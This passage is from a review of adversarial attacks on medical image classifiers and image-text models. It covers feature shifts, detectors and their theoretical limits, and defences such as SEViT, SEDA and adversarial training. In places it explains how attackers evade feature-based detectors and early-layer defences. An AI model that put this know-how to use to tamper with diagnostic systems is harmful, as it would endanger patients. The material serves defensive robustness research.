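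The three medical networks had clean AUCs between 0.58 and 0.63, which left little room for a drop. In tests with altered brightness and contrast, feature similarity for two of them fell to about 0.4 at the first setting, and it was often higher at later settings where the AUC was lower. A large change in feature direction therefore didn't reliably mean a large loss of diagnostic information.

Image-text models have no final layer trained on diagnoses. They turn both the image and written descriptions such as "pneumonia" into feature vectors and choose the description with the more similar vector. If all the vectors have length one and the two descriptions have vectors $t_0$ and $t_1$, the margin is

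$$m = z \cdot (t_1 - t_0)$$

An attack therefore still needs to move the image's features only along one line, and the objective still leaves the sideways part free.

*CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attacked four medical models of this kind with uneven shading, changed display settings and image compression instead of pixel noise, searching for the most harmful combination that kept the image structurally similar to the original. With the loosest similarity limit and the better search method, Rad-CLIP's accuracy on two-class chest X-ray tasks fell from 85.5% to 28.0%, and BioMed-CLIP's on brain MRI fell from 81.5% to 44.0%. Accuracy well below 50% on a two-class task means that the changes reversed many correct answers, so the features of those images had moved closer to the wrong description. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the features also became outliers.

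Fine-tuning doesn't remove the weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that the overall accuracy of fine-tuned medical image-text models fell to about 25% to 26% under PGD attacks across eight types of image. The fine-tuning method may also matter, although the evidence comes from ordinary image defects rather than attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting two foundation models that outline organs and lesions. Models adapted with LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices, lost nearly twice as much accuracy on corrupted images as fully fine-tuned models did.

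*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) tracks how attacks on photographs shift features in CLIP, the general image-text model that many medical versions build on. The features of attacked images moved steadily further from those of the clean images as the perturbation budget grew, and the shift was already visible at small budgets.

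## What the shifts mean for defence

A hospital can defend against attacks by flagging images with abnormal features, changing the network so that its diagnosis depends less on the features that attacks shift, or training the network so that its features shift less. Ma and colleagues' feature-based detectors reached AUCs above 98%, but Yao and colleagues later evaded detectors of this kind by adding the features to the attack's objective.

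### Detection against an attacker who knows the detector

Detectors for non-medical images had already run into this problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten detection methods and concluded that attacked images need not have the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to them.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to expect such failures. In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on an image $x$ at budget $\varepsilon$ if it diagnoses the clean $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or gives the correct diagnosis. Tramèr converts any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and withstands attacks half as large. Given a possibly attacked image $\hat x$, the new classifier takes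 two steps:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector gives a diagnosis, output it.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and output the diagnosis of that image.

Suppose the detector is robust at four grey levels and the attacker changes an X-ray by at most two. Any diagnosis in step 1 is correct, because the attacked X-ray is within four levels of the original. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the original X-ray is within two levels of the attacked one and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image, that image is at most 2 + 2 = 4 levels from the original, so its diagnosis is also correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

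One can also do the reverse and convert a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector for attacks of size $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within $\varepsilon/2$. If an attack of size $\varepsilon$ causes an image to be misdiagnosed, the image halfway between it and the original is still classified correctly, so the detector rejects the attacked image.

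Nobody could run the search in step 2 on a real network, because there are far too many possible images. Tramèr instead uses the theorem as a plausibility check. The conversion needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. A detector that implies a far more robust classifier than anyone has built is therefore suspect, even if that classifier would be too slow to use.

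Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, counting missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary misclassifications as errors. Twelve of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known at the time. These include the original versions of the three detectors that medical studies borrowed most often.

| Detector | Images | Size of attack | Accuracy implied at half that size | Best known classifier at half that size |
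| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($L_2$) | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | Handwritten digits | 4.2 ($L_2$) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |

The main cause, according to Tramèr, is that most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, which ignore the detector, but treated the results as if they held for every attack. Where researchers could prove a defence's accuracy, the results fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% for perturbations up to 4/255, and the best detector with a proven accuracy reached 37% at 8/255.

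This argument means that a detector can't get around the difficulty of building a robust classifier, though it doesn't rule out good detectors. It applies to any detector, whether it examines features, pixels or outputs.

Most medical detection studies report only an AUC, from which Tramèr could derive no useful bound. The detector of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, which adds noise to an image and watches the prediction, is easier to check. For one CNN on chest X-rays, it caught 99.3% of PGD images with 2.9% false alarms, and the CNN was 94% accurate. If those rates held against every attack of the same size, at least 90.4% of X-rays would be classified correctly when clean and flagged when attacked (100% minus 0.7% missed attacks, 2.9% false alarms and 6% CNN errors). That would imply that a classifier exists with 90.4% accuracy under any attack half as large. The accuracy of undefended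 X-ray classifiers often falls to nearly zero when pixels change by a fraction of a grey level.

The rates probably wouldn't hold against an attacker who knew about the added noise, since the four attacks in the test targeted the classifier alone. Such an attacker could keep adjusting the perturbation until the wrong diagnosis persisted despite the noise.

### When ordinary images look like outliers

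An outlier detector must also avoid flagging ordinary images, whose features vary between hospitals. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology models, including several that Wang and colleagues attacked with their universal pattern. They used 2,000 tissue tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres, taking ten tiles from each of ten slides for every available combination.

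In t-SNE plots of the features, the tiles clustered more clearly by medical centre than by cancer type. For one model, Phikon-v2, the position of a tile on the plot was enough to identify its centre almost perfectly. Since t-SNE exaggerates clusters, the measurements on the full features matter more. De Jong and colleagues looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each tile and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre:

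$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{50} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{50} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}$$

Here $y$ is the cancer type, $c$ is the centre, and $j$ runs over the neighbours of tile $i$. The ratio was 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and above 1 only for Virchow2, at 1.2. Simple classifiers trained on the features identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. Staining, scanners and other local procedures leave traces in the image, and the models encode these traces strongly.

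De Jong and colleagues tested no attacks or detectors, so the effect on detection is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Suppose a detector uses the Mahalanobis distance on 128 independent features, and its threshold flags 5% of the clean images at the hospital that built it. If a second hospital's staining shifts every feature by half a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice in any one feature, the average score rises from 128 to 160 and the detector flags more than half of that hospital's clean images. The rescaling that makes this distance so sensitive to sideways movement also makes it sensitive to staining.

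Chest X-rays may have the same problem. In tests by Mansur and colleagues, a change in brightness shifted one network's features about as far, measured by cosine similarity, as a black-box attack shifted another network's.

The second hospital could refit the detector to its own clean images, at least until it changed its stain or scanner. Corrections that work across hospitals are harder to make. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later analysis of 20 pathology models, in which performance still dropped from one centre to another after researchers standardised the stain colours and adjusted the features to remove differences between centres. The effect varies by model. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) reports strong clustering by centre for the model PLIP and much weaker clustering for KEEP.

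False alarms are a burden even within one hospital, because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose attackers alter one scan in 1,000. On average, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector catches 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flags 3.0% of clean scans, so in 1,000 scans it would flag about 30 clean ones and probably the altered one. Staff who checked 30 clean scans for every altered one might soon stop checking carefully.

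### Repairing the features

A network could instead contain the shift before it reaches the diagnosis. In an ordinary final layer, pushing a feature twice as far adds twice as much to a logit, so an attacker profits from large movements. Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, added blocks to a CNN that respond to the distance from learned reference points instead. For a feature vector $f$ and a reference point $c_k$, the response is

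$$\phi_k = \exp\left(-\beta_k \, (f - c_k)^\top \Psi^{-1} (f - c_k)\right)$$

and each block outputs a weighted sum of these responses. The distance is a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, except that the network learns the matrix $\Psi$ during training, along with the reference points and the widths $\beta_k$. With $\beta_k = 1$, the response is 0.37 at a squared distance of 1 and 0.0001 at 9. It can never exceed 1, so pushing features far away from every reference point gains the attacker nothing through this route. The protection is only partial, because the network passes the original features on alongside the mapped ones.

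The X-ray task was to separate images with any of 14 findings from those with none. Five steps of BIM cut the accuracy of an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 from 74% to zero. With the mapping, the network kept its 74% on clean images and scored 63% and 65% under two versions of the attack. The test set had only 200 images, 107 of them with no finding, so a classifier that always predicted "no finding" would have scored 53.5%. The attack was also shorter than those in the other medical studies, which ran 20 to 100 steps.

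Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested on handwritten digits whether the mapping merely hid the gradients. Accuracy was 71% against an attack that uses no gradients and 64% against the most effective gradient-based attack, which is some evidence that the mapping did more than hide them. They also measured how well the classes separated in feature space, again only on digits, and the silhouette score rose from 0.26 to 0.43. Neither this score nor their t-SNE plots measure how far an attack moves an image's features, so the mapping may have worked by making the same movement less harmful.

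Mansur and colleagues tried a different repair on their four chest X-ray models, replacing each local feature vector with the nearest one in a learned codebook of 128 vectors. If a perturbation moves a feature vector only slightly, the nearest codebook entry should stay the same and the shift should disappear. They trained the modified models on clean images only, then tested them on attacked, noisy and altered ones.

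The codebook failed as a defence, and the AUC fell for all four models. I-JEPA had the largest drop, from 0.70 on clean images to an average of 0.55. Mansur and colleagues attribute the failure to the small codebook and the lack of altered images in training. The design may also be at fault, because it adds the original features back to the rounded ones before classification, so the shift still reaches the classifier.

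### Relying on early layers

Attacks changed the early tokens of a vision transformer only slightly, so Almalik and colleagues added small classifiers to its first five blocks and combined their predictions with the model's own output by vote. This defence, SEViT, lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 percentage points for chest X-rays and 12 for retinal photographs.

The classifiers can also expose an attack by disagreeing. Almalik and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of every pair of classifiers and combined the results into one score:

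$$\|A\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, q_j)$$

The classifiers should agree on a clean image, so the score should be near zero. The average AUC was 0.93 against PGD, BIM, CW and AutoPGD (PGD with an automatic step size) for attacks that had fooled the transformer. It was 0.76 against FGSM on retinal photographs. Unlike an outlier detector, this score does not require a model of where clean features usually lie. That might make it less sensitive to a change of hospital, though none of these studies tested this.

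All of these results assume an attacker who has the transformer's weights but doesn't know about the extra classifiers. In the retinal results, raising the BIM budget tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.03, lowered the vote's accuracy only from 77.50% to 77.06%. An attack designed to fool the early classifiers should have done more damage at the larger budget.

The early features may therefore have moved little only because the attack's objective did not require them to. Yao and colleagues' stress test, which directly pushed the activations of a chosen layer, suggests that attackers can target a specific layer. Almalik and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary images in which attacking several intermediate layers of a transformer at once was stronger than attacking its final output. They left testing against a fully informed attacker to future work.

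The follow-up by Imam, Almakky and colleagues (2023), in *SEDA*, doesn't fill this gap. They replaced the extra classifiers with small CNNs, trained those on attacked images as well as clean ones, and then trained a single compact network to imitate the combined vote. On what appear to be the same tuberculosis X-rays, at a budget of 0.03, the accuracies in percent were:

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD |
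| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer alone | 55.65 | 32.62 | 23.77 |
| Transformer with three early classifiers | 84.64 | 82.75 | 81.30 |
| Compact network (SEDA) | 89.86 | 90.87 | 92.46 |

AutoPGD was the most damaging attack on the transformer and the least damaging on the compact network. It searches harder than a single-step attack, so it shouldn't do less harm when it targets the network under test. Imam and colleagues probably made the attacked images using the original transformer and reused them on the compact network. If so, their results provide little evidence of how well SEDA would resist an attacker who targets it directly.

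### Adversarial training and feature movement

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) calls adversarial training the most effective defence, although it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images. Basic adversarial training teaches a classifier to diagnose attacked images correctly but does not limit how far the features move, so researchers have to measure whether the features also become more stable.

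Ismalej and colleagues made such measurements on 48 small, fully connected networks that they trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. Three of the networks saw only clean digits. The other 45 covered three kinds of attack, five budgets and three random starts. All the attacks take a single step along the gradient $g$ and differ only in how they scale it:

$$\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \varepsilon \cdot \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \varepsilon \cdot \frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

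Ismalej and colleagues first tested each network against the kind of attack it had trained on, which was FGSM, an $L_2$ attack, or an attack that divides the gradient by its largest entry (called the max-scaled attack here). At the highest perturbation budget, the max-scaled network lost 17 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 33 for the FGSM network and 40 for the $L_2$ network.

The max-scaled network ranked last of the three on the feature measures. Averaged over all three attacks, it had the largest normalised displacement (0.233) and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.30). Ismalej and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy and feature stability can rank the same defences in opposite ways.

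The reversal comes mostly from some attacks being harder to resist than others. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, whereas the max-scaled attack changes only the pixel with the largest gradient by that much. With a gradient of (1, 0.1, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, FGSM changes each pixel by 0.1, and the max-scaled attack changes them by 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. At the highest budget, 32/255, the average Euclidean size of the perturbation was 2.63 for FGSM, 1.50 for the $L_2$ attack and 0.64 for the max-scaled attack. The max-scaled network was trained on this weakest attack, and its own test used only that attack.

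The ranking changes when every network faces the same attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent at the highest budget.

| Network trained on | Clean digits | FGSM | $L_2$ attack | Max-scaled attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean digits only | 89.3 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 51.4 |
| FGSM | 85.9 | 53.3 | 38.9 | 75.6 |
| $L_2$ attack | 89.7 | 48.5 | 49.9 | 75.8 |
| Max-scaled attack | 91.4 | 19.2 | 24.8 | 74.1 |

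The max-scaled network was the least accurate of the three defended networks under every attack, and it also did worst on the feature measures. The best defence depends on the measure, since the FGSM network had the smallest displacement but the $L_2$ network was slightly more accurate on average over the three attacks.

Accuracy and displacement also improved by different amounts. Under FGSM at the highest budget, displacement was 0.300 for the max-scaled network, 0.414 for the undefended network and 0.206 for the FGSM network. The max-scaled network therefore achieved about 55% of the FGSM network's reduction in displacement but only 25% of its reduction in accuracy loss. A network's features can apparently move less under attack without the network classifying many more images correctly. In all 45 comparisons, the defended network's features moved no further than the undefended network's.

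The neighbour recovery rates depend heavily on the three-dimensional map that Ismalej and colleagues used to calculate them. For the undefended network under FGSM at 16/255, the rate was 0.247 on the map and 0.874 on the raw features. The max-scaled network's rate of 0.30 therefore probably understates how many attacked digits stayed near their originals in the raw feature space.

Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for medical images. This experiment used networks with two hidden layers, images of digits and one-step attacks. The point about unequal attacks should still apply, though, because it doesn't depend on the images. In a medical study, testing each defence only against the attack used to train it can make the defence trained on the easiest attack look best.

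### Recent medical defences

Recent medical defences mostly report accuracy alone. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined adversarial training with artificial changes of contrast and other properties, on mammograms, chest X-rays and lung ultrasound. Their loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, p(x+\delta)) + \lambda \, \mathrm{JSD}\left(p(x),\, p(x_{aug}),\, p(x+\delta)\right)$$

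where $x_{aug}$ is the altered image and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when all three sets of class probabilities are the same. They report better accuracy under attack than six other training methods, while clean accuracy stayed high. Their measures were accuracy and the Brier score, which also reflects how well the predicted probabilities match the outcomes. The second term keeps the probabilities together, but the features could still move a long way in directions that don't affect the logits.

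*Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a defence that modifies the incoming image while the model is in use. The paper includes six medical datasets and reports accuracy by default.

Mansur and colleagues are an exception, because they report both AUC and feature similarity. They left each of their chest X-ray models unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it, called the predictor, and a final classifier. Training used clean and altered copies of the same X-rays, with this loss:

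$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{BCE}(p(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{BCE}(p(\tilde x), y) + \lambda\left(1 - \cos(z_p, \tilde z_p)\right)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss for several yes-or-no findings. The predictor outputs $z_p$ for the clean X-ray $x$ and $\tilde z_p$ for its altered copy $\tilde x$. The cosine similarity between the two outputs rose above 0.97 in nearly every case. The average AUC on altered images rose from 0.58 to 0.68 for I-JEPA and from 0.54 to 0.62 for CheXWorld, but by only about 0.02 for the other two models.

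The similarity is less impressive than it looks because the last term of the loss optimizes it directly, although Mansur and colleagues describe it as a measure they never optimized. They also trained on the same kinds of change they used for testing, at the strongest setting. Only the predictor's output became stable. The underlying models didn't change, so their features still shift as far as before.

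High cosine similarity can also come from making the feature vectors of all X-rays point in nearly the same direction. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. If a predictor adds (5, 5) to both, the results, (6, 5) and (5, 6), have a similarity of 0.98, although the distance between them hasn't changed. Comparing the predictor's outputs for two different patients would show how much of the 0.97 comes from this.

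The gain in AUC is similarly ambiguous. A plain linear classifier on I-JEPA's unaltered features reached 0.75 on clean X-rays, while the original predictor and classifier reached only 0.65. Some of the improvement under attack may come from training a weak predictor for longer.
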